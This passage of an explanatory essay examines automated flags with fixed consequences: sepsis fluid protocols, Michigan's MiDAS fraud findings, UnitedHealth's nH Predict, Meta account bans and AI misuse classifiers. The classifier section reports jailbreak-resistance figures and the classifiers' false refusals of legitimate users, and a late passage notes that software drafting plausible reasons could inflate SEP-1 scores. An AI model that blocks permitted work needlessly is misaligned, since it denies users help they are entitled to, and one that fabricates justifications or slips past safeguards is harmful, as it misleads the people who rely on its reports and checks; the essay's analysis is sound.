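Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2008), in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, looked for signs of cheating in data from more than 8,000 practices for 2005–06. The median practice excluded 5.3% of its patients, and half of all practices excluded between 4.0% and 6.9%. Doctors excluded more patients from targets that required a treatment or a particular result, such as a blood pressure reading, than from those that required only a routine check. Honest use would produce this pattern, since a treatment is more likely than a measurement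 to be wrong for a patient. Cheating could also produce it, because those targets are the hardest to meet and doctors would gain most by excluding patients from them.

The researchers concluded there was little evidence of widespread gaming, and estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. The low exclusion rates limit how much gaming there can have been. But the characteristics of patients and practices explained only 2.7% of the variation in these rates, so most of the variation must have come from something else. That could be habits of record-keeping, honest disagreement about who should be treated, or gaming by a minority of practices.

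Later work found some signs that practices excluded patients for financial gain. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, found that exclusions rose more in Scottish practices that stood to gain money from them. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012), in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, found that English practices in 2008–09 gave logistical reasons for about 41% of exclusions, patient refusal for 30%, and clinical reasons for only 19%. Practices that had missed the maximum payment the year before recorded more refusals. They may have overstated refusals to improve their figures, or they may have missed the payment because more of their patients really did refuse.

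Researchers can argue about the exclusions in the British scheme because each one was recorded with a reason. SEP-1 counts a smaller fluid volume with a documented reason as an ordinary pass, so a hospital that used this exception for half its patients would not stand out.

### Whether the reasons were right

To find out whether doctors excluded the right patients, someone has to read the cases, because a low exclusion rate does not show this. Persell, Dolan and colleagues (2010) did so in *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures*, at a large American internal medicine practice. The practice's software reminded doctors about 16 measures of preventive care and chronic disease, and let them record a medical reason for not following one. Over seven months the doctors recorded 650 exceptions, and a panel of fellow physicians judged each one.

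In 36 cases (5.5%), the doctor used the tool without giving a medical reason. Of the other 614, the panel considered 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. These doctors used their discretion far better than most of the bail judges and hiring managers who overrode an algorithm, though the comparison is loose because the panel judged whether each reason was medically sound, not whether the patient did better as a result. Physicians may also be generous to colleagues whose reasoning resembles their own.

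The panel found no mistakes among the exceptions for heart failure but rejected about 11% of those for diabetes. When the reviewers told doctors about the 19 inappropriate exceptions, the doctors changed treatment in 8 cases, so some of the errors had been misunderstandings that a colleague could correct.

No payment depended on the answers the practice's doctors gave, and Persell and colleagues caution that money might change the results. Hospital payments do depend on SEP-1, and nobody applying it has to judge whether a reason is sound. A reviewer following Medicare's rules would have rejected the 36 exceptions that came without a reason and accepted the 19 that were wrong.

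## What happened when flags in other fields carried fixed consequences?

A nurse or doctor who sees a reason to withhold fluid can usually speak up before the treatment starts. In Michigan's unemployment system, by contrast, a flag could lead to a fraud finding, a heavy penalty and a seized tax refund without any employee looking at the case. Social media platforms and AI companies also attach fixed consequences to flags. Patients accuse a large health insurer of doing the same, which the insurer denies.

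### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

From about 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to search for fraud. An opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how it worked. The software compared what claimants told the agency with what employers reported, and flagged claims where the two did not match. It used "logic trees", sets of if-then rules that the agency had written, rather than a learned model.

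Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earns each week, so the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and honestly claims benefits for the other seven. Her average is:

$6,500 / 13 = $500 per week

She now appears to have earned $500 in every week for which she reported no wages.

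After a flag, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she dealt with the agency online, or 14 if she used paper. If she missed the deadline, the agency's rules treated her silence as intentional fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even when she indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not determine intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. After a fraud finding, it ended any current benefits and sent her a demand for the overpaid money plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. If she neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

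Kristen Mendyk's case went through most of these steps. The agency mailed its questionnaire and findings to an address she had left, and in February 2014 it billed her for $9,355 in overpaid benefits and $22,702 in penalties. Over the next two years, it collected almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She accepts that she misreported her wages but says it was a mistake. During her bankruptcy, however, she signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. Still, the system had classified her misreporting as intentional long before anyone asked her about it.

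A claimant who wanted an exception had to appeal to an administrative law judge within 30 days. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, and many people learned of the finding only after the deadline. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. A year later the agency determined that she had committed fraud because she had not replied, and demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits, which was careless but not evidence that she had lied in 2013.

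Employees could also decide cases themselves, using the same logic trees. CSG, a consulting company advising the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. An examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager for approval. Even this safer design would have made it easier to agree with the software than to override it, much as Melissa Beebe found with the sepsis protocol at UC Davis. CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

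The best-known figure for the system's errors is 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) traces it to an early review that covered only some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, repeats it as the error rate for the whole period. The state's full review, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published as *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gives a lower but still very high figure. It covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator:

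0.85 × 40,195 + 0.44 × 22,589 ≈ 44,100 reversals, or 70%

Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases. The review found about nine times that many unsupported findings among people who had not appealed, which shows that an appeals process can miss most errors even when it works properly for the people who use it.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, but it does not show how much. The agency did not assign cases at random and may have sent investigators a different kind of case. Even 44% is a terrible record for decisions that an investigator had supposedly checked. The agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement when *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. An investigator who accepts the averaged figures will reach the same wrong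 answer as the software.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. When a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not cooperate. In most of the reversals in the full review, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The flag had correctly identified a discrepancy in those cases, and the problem, as in Adam Hart's story, was the action attached to it.

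The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began refunding more than $20.8 million after the review. Refunds could not repair all the harm to the people Carr describes, who lost homes, cars and the ability to sign a lease. A court did not approve a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them until January 2024.

Michigan also changed its law through *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which prohibited fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy a computer had identified. The rule remains in the *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936). An employee must examine the facts and "independently determine" that the violation was wilful or intentional. The agency now needs weekly wage information from the employer to establish fraud over unreported earnings, a requirement that directly addresses the averaging error. The usual penalty for a first offence has fallen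 to the amount overpaid. On 9 November 2026 the state launched a replacement system called MiUI. Officials want it to automate standard procedures so that staff have more time for complex claims, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

The dispute over nH Predict concerns a looser link between prediction and action. The program predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home that provides rehabilitation. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, acquired the program when it bought the company naviHealth in 2020. It uses the program for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance that the government pays for in place of ordinary Medicare.

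Nobody has shown that the software cuts off payment by itself. The allegation is that managers made staff follow it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that internal documents set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm had projected. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, that would be:

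20 days × 0.01 = 0.2 days ≈ 5 hours

If the goal applied to each patient, it left practically no room for judgment. If it applied to the average across an employee's patients, she could keep one longer only by sending another home early. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum rejects the whole account. Its spokesperson told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide to inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

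The insurer must notify a patient at least two days before it stops paying for nursing home care, and the patient can then appeal to an independent reviewer for a fast decision. Two days is very little time for someone recovering from a stroke or a broken hip. A patient who loses must leave or pay for the care themselves while pursuing further appeals.

The lawsuit's complaint alleges an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reversed. But it also estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and even if both succeeded, they would reveal almost nothing about the other 998. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which raises the reversal rate. But Michigan's experience is a reason not to assume that people who don't appeal have no case.

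A Senate investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). This fits the plaintiffs' theory, but it does not establish that the predictions caused the increase, since a company that hires a new contractor to manage costs may become stricter in many ways at once. The denial rate also does not show which denials were wrong.

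Families of patients filed the suit in November 2023. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the main question is whether it kept that promise. The court refused the company's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend when care should end. Those documents could show whether the alleged targets existed and what happened to employees who missed them. The court did not require the company to disclose the program's source code.

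The court has not ruled on the central allegation. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the suit can cover all affected members. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

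Medicare's rules changed while the suit was getting under way. Since January 2024, 42 CFR 422.101(c) has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In guidance the following month, CMS told insurers how this applies to software that predicts the length of a stay. A plan may use the prediction to help it decide, but it must reassess the patient's condition before ending coverage and may not end it on the prediction alone. Medicare thus forbids insurers to treat a predicted average as a rule for every patient, although its own SEP-1 measure does something close to that with the fluid dose.

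### Child-safety bans on Instagram and Facebook

Online platforms scan large numbers of posts and accounts for signs of child sexual exploitation. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, says it enforces its rules with a combination of AI and human oversight, so it is unclear how large a role the software played in any given ban.

Flagged users usually lose their accounts. In 2025, the BBC reported in *Angry, confused and worried about police* that tens of thousands of people had complained of mistaken bans, some for supposedly breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. One was Yassmine Boussihmed, a 26-year-old Dutch woman who, according to CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons*, lost an account with more than 5,000 followers that promoted her dress shop. Users also reasonably feared that the police would get involved, because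 US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse that works with the police.

Users could appeal, but some waited a long time. Talon Doak, a music producer in Calgary, appealed as soon as Meta disabled his business account in April. Meta told him to expect an answer in one or two days, but about 130 days later he had heard nothing more, according to CTV News in *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*. A children's intensive-care nurse in California went to a local television station because she could not reach anyone at Meta, according to the AI Incident Database. *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, in The Annapurna Express, reports that users often needed a paid subscription to speak to a human reviewer.

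These reports show that mistakes happened but not how often. Some people who complain of a wrongful ban may have deserved it, and some who were wrongly banned may have opened a new account instead of complaining. Even a low error rate matters at Meta's scale. The Annapurna Express reports that in July the company removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised content involving children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, Meta would have falsely accused 6,350 account holders of one of the most stigmatised crimes. If 10% were wrong, it would have falsely accused 63,500. We can't tell from complaints to journalists which rate is closer to the truth.

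Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups in June but denied a wider one. It restored some accounts after journalists raised the cases. This helped those users, but the appeals process did not help anyone whose account was restored only after the BBC called.

### AI companies' misuse classifiers

AI companies use similar flags in their own products. A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories, checks what users ask and what the main model writes. If it detects something that could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the software can stop the answer immediately. No employee could read every conversation fast enough to do this.

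Anthropic published measurements of an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company trained classifiers on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content, then tested them with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

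An increase of 0.38 points sounds negligible, but dangerous requests are very rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, that the classifier catches all of them, and that it also blocks 0.38% of the rest. Its positive predictive value is:

100 / (100 + 3,800) ≈ 2.6%

On these assumptions, 38 of every 39 people it stops had legitimate requests. These 38 are likely to be biologists, doctors and students, because their questions most resemble the forbidden ones.

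In its September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes flag normal content, and said it had cut these false flags tenfold since first describing the system. A cut of that size would raise the positive predictive value in the example to about 21%. The announcement did not include the number of legitimate users whose work the classifiers still interrupted.

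Anthropic also softened the consequence by letting users whose conversations the classifier interrupted continue them with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered less dangerous in this area. Customers in biological research and cybersecurity could ask to join an allowlist. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. OpenAI rerouted requests that looked like risky hacking to a less capable model, and let security professionals verify their identity to get fuller access. It expected to reroute only a very small part of its traffic, but that is not a measure of how often the flags were wrong.

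Vetting exempts a person once, instead of making a new exception for each request. This suits a virologist who would otherwise trigger the same false flag every day. It is less help to a student or independent researcher who has no institution to vouch for them, and it relies on vetted users not misusing their access.

### When does a score count as a decision?

UnitedHealth's defence is that its software only informs people who make the decisions. European law has a test for such claims. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can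 still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision about her, since the lender had decided on the loan.

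The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, people could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that could explain it would not have to. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

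This test depends on how people use a score, so a human signature on a form is not conclusive. Whether UnitedHealth's staff had a target of 1% would matter a great deal, and a Michigan employee who applied the same logic trees as the software would be hard to defend. Neither case falls under EU law, and the ruling concerned credit, so applying it to a hospital's sepsis flag would extend it.

The phrase "draws strongly" is also hard to interpret. A doctor who follows a model's advice 95% of the time may be approving it without thought, or she may be checking each case and finding that the model is usually right. To tell which, someone would have to look at what she does when the model is wrong, which is how researchers measure automation bias.

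Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Many systems for assessing credit or eligibility for public benefits fall into this category. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

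These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 22 has applied since 2018, but it protects people only after an automated decision. Article 14 is meant to make such decisions easier to correct before they cause harm.

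### What could have waited?

Urgency favours hardwiring in sepsis care, but there is almost none in unemployment fraud. Nearly two years passed between Cahoo's last benefit payment and the finding against her, so waiting another week for an employee to phone her would have made almost no difference to the state. The other cases fall between these two in urgency.

| Action | What waiting for a person could cost | Whether the action can be undone |
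|---|---|---|
| Giving sepsis fluids | Organs may get too little blood | Only slowly, and hardest in patients with failing kidneys |
| Penalising a claimant | Very little, since the payments are old | Money can be repaid, but a lost home usually cannot be recovered |
| Ending nursing-home coverage | The insurer pays for extra days | Payment can resume, but missed rehabilitation may leave lasting harm |
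| Banning an account | Abuse material may spread | The account can return, though lost income and reputation may not |
| Blocking a request to an AI model | A dangerous answer may reach the user | Usually, by rephrasing or using another model |

Automation was hardest to justify for fraud penalties, which were not urgent and were very hard to undo for people without savings. It is easiest to justify for blocking an AI model's answer, because the answer can't be taken back once the user has read it. A wrongly blocked user usually loses only some time, though a doctor with an urgent question could lose more.

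Sepsis fluids are harder to place than any of these, because both acting and waiting can cause irreversible harm. A refund a year later is worth something to a wrongly accused claimant, but a patient whose lungs have filled with fluid needs an exception to the protocol within minutes. One advantage of sepsis care is that a trained person is with the patient when the flag appears. Michigan's claimants had to discover that a decision existed, work out what had gone wrong and persuade a distant agency to look again, and they appealed fewer than one in ten cases.

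## Which actions should run automatically, and which should wait?

When a patient is flagged, a hospital can start some steps of the sepsis bundle automatically and hold the others until a clinician has seen the patient. A step is suited to automation if delay is harmful, a mistake would do little harm or staff could reverse it, and nearly every flagged patient needs the same thing.

Blood cultures meet these conditions well. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of 325 emergency patients in which 31.4% of cultures taken before antibiotics were positive, compared with 19.4% of those taken about 70 minutes after. A late culture can therefore miss an infection that an early one would have found. An unnecessary culture usually does little harm, although skin bacteria can contaminate it and lead doctors to treat an infection the patient does not have.

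The strength of a guideline's recommendation is not enough to decide which steps to automate. In SCCM's podcast *Key Updates for the 2026 Adult Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines* (2026), Hallie Prescott, who co-chaired the guideline panel, says that a conditional recommendation applies perhaps two thirds of the time and a strong one about 95% of the time. The lactate test and the 30 mL/kg fluid dose both have conditional recommendations. If neither suits the remaining third of patients, automating the test would subject them to an unneeded blood draw, while automating the fluid could seriously harm them.

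Antibiotics are a harder case. Prescott and colleagues report that 10% to 30% of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection. But in a trial with 872 emergency patients, a standard one-hour treatment bundle got antibiotics to patients 73 minutes sooner, although its effect on deaths was uncertain (relative risk 0.81, interval 0.48 to 1.39). A reasonable compromise is for the flag to prompt the pharmacy to prepare the drug while a clinician decides whether to give it, with a deadline of an hour if the patient may be in shock.

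The table sets out a design along these lines. No trial has tested the whole combination.

| Step | What the flag sets off | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Calling staff to the bedside | Immediate call | Evidence, with mixed results |
| Blood cultures and lactate test | Immediate blood draw | Evidence that late cultures find less, and the argument that the harm is small |
| Antibiotics | Preparation, then a clinician's decision by a deadline | Observational evidence on delay, and argument |
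| First small dose of fluid | A check for kidney failure, heart failure and fluid overload, then the dose | Physiology and argument |
| More fluid | Nothing until someone re-examines the patient | One trial in adults, and analogy with children's care |

Some hospitals already divide the bundle this way. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes one where nurses draw blood for lactate and cultures after a positive screen, but only a physician can order antibiotics. That screen requires the nurse to suspect an infection, so it is more selective than many automated flags. Most hospitals in published studies automate even less. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a review of 17 studies, found that a positive screen always led staff to notify a clinician, but only two studies let nurses start the tests.

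### Checks before the fluid

A precondition check holds an order until certain facts are known. For sepsis fluid, the software would look for dialysis, heart failure, and signs of excess fluid, such as crackles in the lungs. If it finds one, it should hold the order and call a clinician, but not cancel the fluid, because the evidence on these patients is too uncertain to justify a ban. Prescott and colleagues think fluid usually does harm only at volumes far larger than the standard dose, such as more than 50 mL/kg. That seems too optimistic, since ARISE FLUIDS found more pulmonary oedema at about 37 mL/kg. Even so, a diagnosis of kidney failure does not show how much fluid a patient needs today.

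The check for kidney or heart failure is most likely to fail when the software treats a blank in the record as a "no". Suppose 15 of 100 flagged patients have one of these conditions, but the record shows it for only 10 of them. The software clears the other 90 patients, including 5 for whom the full dose may be dangerous. Suppose also that 20 of those 90 have no usable medical history, and that 4 of the 5 missed patients are among them. If the software marks these 20 as "unknown" and refers them to the nurse, it clears 70 patients automatically, only one of whom is at risk.

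Clinicians' notes can fill some of the gaps. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that read the notes of patients whose sepsis scores were near the threshold, checking for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. Across 754 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, and the system still caught 70.8% of sepsis cases. A hospital could use a similar tool to search for mentions of dialysis, but the study did not test this. An ambulance patient may not have any notes yet, but the nurse can look for a catheter in seconds.

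Old records can cause the opposite mistake. A patient who has since had a successful kidney transplant may still carry a code for dialysis, and a check that blocked fluid based on that code would withhold treatment needlessly. The case for precondition checks rests mainly on argument, so a hospital that adopts them should measure how often they delay fluid for patients who need it.

### A small dose, then another look

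Staff can also give the fluid in stages. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Sepsis Clinical Pathway* starts with a rapid dose of 20 mL/kg for most children. For those with a weak heart, fluid in the lungs, severe anaemia or poor kidney function, it advises clinicians to consider 5 to 10 mL/kg every 10 to 20 minutes. A 20-kilogram child in this group would get 100 to 200 mL at a time instead of 400 mL.

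These smaller doses do not necessarily add up to less fluid. Over an hour, the slowest and fastest schedules give:

3 doses × 5 mL/kg = 15 mL/kg

6 doses × 10 mL/kg = 60 mL/kg

Clinicians have several chances to stop giving fluid because they check every child for heart failure every 15 minutes. According to the plan, if crackles or an enlarged liver appear and the circulation has not improved, more fluid will probably do little good. The plan also suggests an ultrasound of the heart, but staff should not delay drugs that support the circulation while they wait for one.

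This plan is only an analogy for adults, because children differ from adults and a treatment plan doesn't show whether it works. The closest evidence from adults is ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, in which patients did better on a combined measure when staff adjusted treatment to their response. Clinicians in that trial gave further fluid only to patients whose hearts responded to it. One way to test for this response is to raise the patient's legs, which sends blood from the leg veins back to the heart. If the heart then pumps more, fluid may help. Lowering the legs ends the test without leaving extra fluid in the body. The guideline suggests using such tests rather than examination alone, but rates the evidence as low certainty.

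Giving fluid in stages takes more staff time than giving a single large dose. If an overloaded nurse gives the first 250 mL and nobody returns for an hour, the patient may get too little fluid. A hospital should therefore adopt staged doses only if it can staff the reassessments.

### Bringing a team instead of a treatment

The 2026 guideline suggests that hospitals use a "sepsis huddle" or "code sepsis", in which a positive screen brings a team to the bedside. According to Prescott in the SCCM podcast, a huddle usually gathers people already caring for the patient, such as the nurse, the charge nurse, the physician and perhaps a pharmacist. A code sepsis usually brings a dedicated response team. Either team examines and discusses the patient, and speeds up diagnosis and treatment.

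This lets a hospital automate the urgent part without deciding the treatment in advance. It can also help patients who don't have sepsis, because the team may find a bleed or a failing heart. In Hart's story, if he, the charge nurse and a physician had met at the bedside, the physician's involvement would not have depended on overhearing the argument.

The evidence for huddles is mixed. Prescott and colleagues found studies in which patients got antibiotics faster and fewer died, but also several that found no difference in either. They cite the large SCREEN trial in support of huddles, but it tested alerts, training and feedback, so it provides little evidence on whether a team needs to meet. They expect huddles to help less in hospitals that already recognise and treat sepsis quickly.

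A team can still end up following a fixed protocol that leaves little room for exceptions. In *The Use of an Early Alert System to Improve Compliance*, a loudspeaker call brought a team within 10 minutes, and its arrival started the bundle through a standard order set. *Time to Huddle* (Lowerre, Silverman and McGehee, 2018) describes a children's unit that adapted its huddle form to make sure staff completed every bundle element within an hour. Two other hospitals left more room for exceptions. In *The impact of a sepsis performance improvement program in the emergency department*, the team aimed to assess patients within 15 minutes and then advised the admitting specialty's physician on tests and treatment. *Implementation of a Sepsis Code Protocol at an Academic Institution in Colombia* describes a hospital that replaced uniform targets with care for each patient's needs and has an emergency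 physician confirm the suspicion of sepsis first.

Huddles also cost time. If one flag in five is correct and four people spend 15 minutes on each, the hospital spends this much staff time for every patient with sepsis:

5 flags × 4 people × 15 minutes = 300 minutes, or 5 hours

*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that the University of Michigan's children's hospital reduces this burden by adding a second screen between a sensitive first alert and the huddle.

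### When the model should not answer

A model can also abstain when it cannot classify a patient reliably. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how COMPOSER, the model used in San Diego, does this with a method called conformal prediction.

COMPOSER first condenses an hour of a patient's data into a short list of numbers. It then compares that list with two reference sets from its training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. The more a case differs from the rest of a set, the more unusual it is. For each set, the software calculates:

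p = reference cases at least as unusual as the new case / all reference cases

COMPOSER labels a case indeterminate and gives no sepsis prediction if p, the share of cases in a set that are as unusual as the new patient, is 0.05 or less for both the sepsis set and the non-sepsis set. Suppose each set has 200 cases. If only 6 sepsis cases and 4 non-sepsis cases are as unusual as the patient, the p values are 0.03 and 0.02, and COMPOSER makes no prediction. If 30 sepsis cases are as unusual, p for that set is 0.15, and COMPOSER estimates the patient's risk. The estimate may still be low, because resembling one of the sets only makes a case familiar enough to assess.

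In tests on more than 6 million hourly assessments, COMPOSER abstained on about 20% of assessments for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Abstentions were more common than the 0.05 cut-off might suggest because the researchers chose the reference cases partly by how much data was missing, so an ordinary patient with few test results can look unfamiliar. At the two hospitals, COMPOSER raised roughly 80% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. It typically abstained in every relevant hour for only about 1% of sepsis patients, though abstaining in one crucial hour could still delay treatment.

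Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones. A hospital has to decide this before it switches the model on, because a nurse who sees no alert may assume the patient is at low risk. The screen should show that the model could not assess the patient and, if possible, why. If data are missing, staff can take vital signs or order tests, as the researchers suggest. If the patient is unusual for another reason, someone should examine her. In the emergency departments, COMPOSER abstained on about 15% of assessments of patients without sepsis. That is about three patients at any time in a 20-bed unit, so summoning a team each time would be excessive. An urgent call makes more sense if the patient also has worrying vital signs or the model keeps abstaining.

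Abstention would probably not have helped Hart's patient. The 2021 version of COMPOSER used 40 vital signs, laboratory results and other basic facts, but no diagnoses. These could show a raised creatinine level but not whether a patient was on dialysis. Later versions include other illnesses, but hospitals treat many people with kidney failure, so such a patient may resemble others in the training data. The model could then predict her sepsis correctly, and the standard fluid dose could still harm her. A hospital therefore needs separate checks for whether the model can make a reliable prediction for a patient and whether the treatment suits her.

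### Stopping, resuming and making amends

Software engineers have long had to plan for exceptions, events that prevent a program from continuing normally. A program can stop the task, or fix the problem and resume where it left off. If earlier steps have already taken effect, it can also compensate for them. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step of a long database task with a compensating step. For example, if a travel agency books a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight.

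In a sepsis pipeline, if the team finds that a patient's blood pressure is low because of bleeding, staff should stop the sepsis bundle and treat the bleeding. If the software has held the fluid because the patient's history is unknown, a physician who examines her can let the order resume. The software must then continue from the right place, because restarting the whole order could repeat a dose she has already had.

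Compensating for a mistaken action is harder in medicine than in travel bookings. Stopping an unnecessary antibiotic does not undo its effects on the patient's gut bacteria. Surplus fluid is hardest to remove from patients with failing kidneys, who are also among those most likely to be harmed by it. This is the strongest reason to make the check before giving fluid.

Every hold also needs a time limit and a safe default, the action that follows if nobody answers. Michigan's unemployment agency chose a bad default when it treated a failure to reply as fraud. In sepsis, neither the full fluid dose nor an indefinite wait is safe for everyone. If the first physician does not respond within, say, 10 minutes, the software should call another. Meanwhile, a standing order could let the nurse give a small first dose to a patient with low blood pressure and no sign of kidney failure, heart failure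 or fluid overload. For a patient with one of those problems, the software should keep the fluid on hold and call more senior staff.

Antibiotics should have a different default. If a patient may be in shock and has no known allergy, one unnecessary dose is usually less dangerous than a long delay, so physicians could authorise nurses in advance to give the antibiotic when the deadline passes. This argument relies on an analogy with software, and a hospital would need to test whether its staff answer in time.

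### What a 2026 review proposes

Some researchers want AI to help choose the dose as well. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that recommends a range of fluid volumes within built-in limits and explains its reasoning, while a clinician makes the decision. The review criticises fixed volumes, though Nguyen also worked on Townsend's favourable study of SEP-1.

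A range is better than a single number because it shows clinicians how uncertain the estimate is. But the evidence that software can set a good range is weak. The best-known system, AI Clinician, learned from the records of 96,156 intensive care patients, and deaths were lowest when doctors' doses had matched its recommendations. That does not show that following it saves lives, because patients who recover easily may get ordinary doses that the software would also choose, while doctors may try unusual doses on patients who are getting worse. Another study predicted a 22% relative reduction in deaths, but the estimate came from a model, not from treating patients. One system for automatic fluid dosing used data from bleeding sheep, which need fluid for a different reason than people with sepsis do.

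Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and oppose letting such software act without supervision until stronger evidence supports it. They propose that a hospital first run the model silently for several weeks and compare its alerts with clinicians' judgments. Once alerts go live, a trained nurse would review each one before contacting the treating team. Duke's Sepsis Watch uses nurses in this way, and studies associate it with faster antibiotic treatment. In another programme, which combined automated monitoring with nurses and remote consultations, SEP-1 compliance rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Neither finding shows how much the nurses contributed.

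The review also suggests that AI could help document departures from the bundle, but this use needs more caution. SEP-1's reviewers accept almost any written reason for a smaller volume, so software that drafts plausible reasons could raise a hospital's score without improving care. It would be safer if the software gathered the examination findings and the clinician wrote the reason.

### One patient, from flag to treatment

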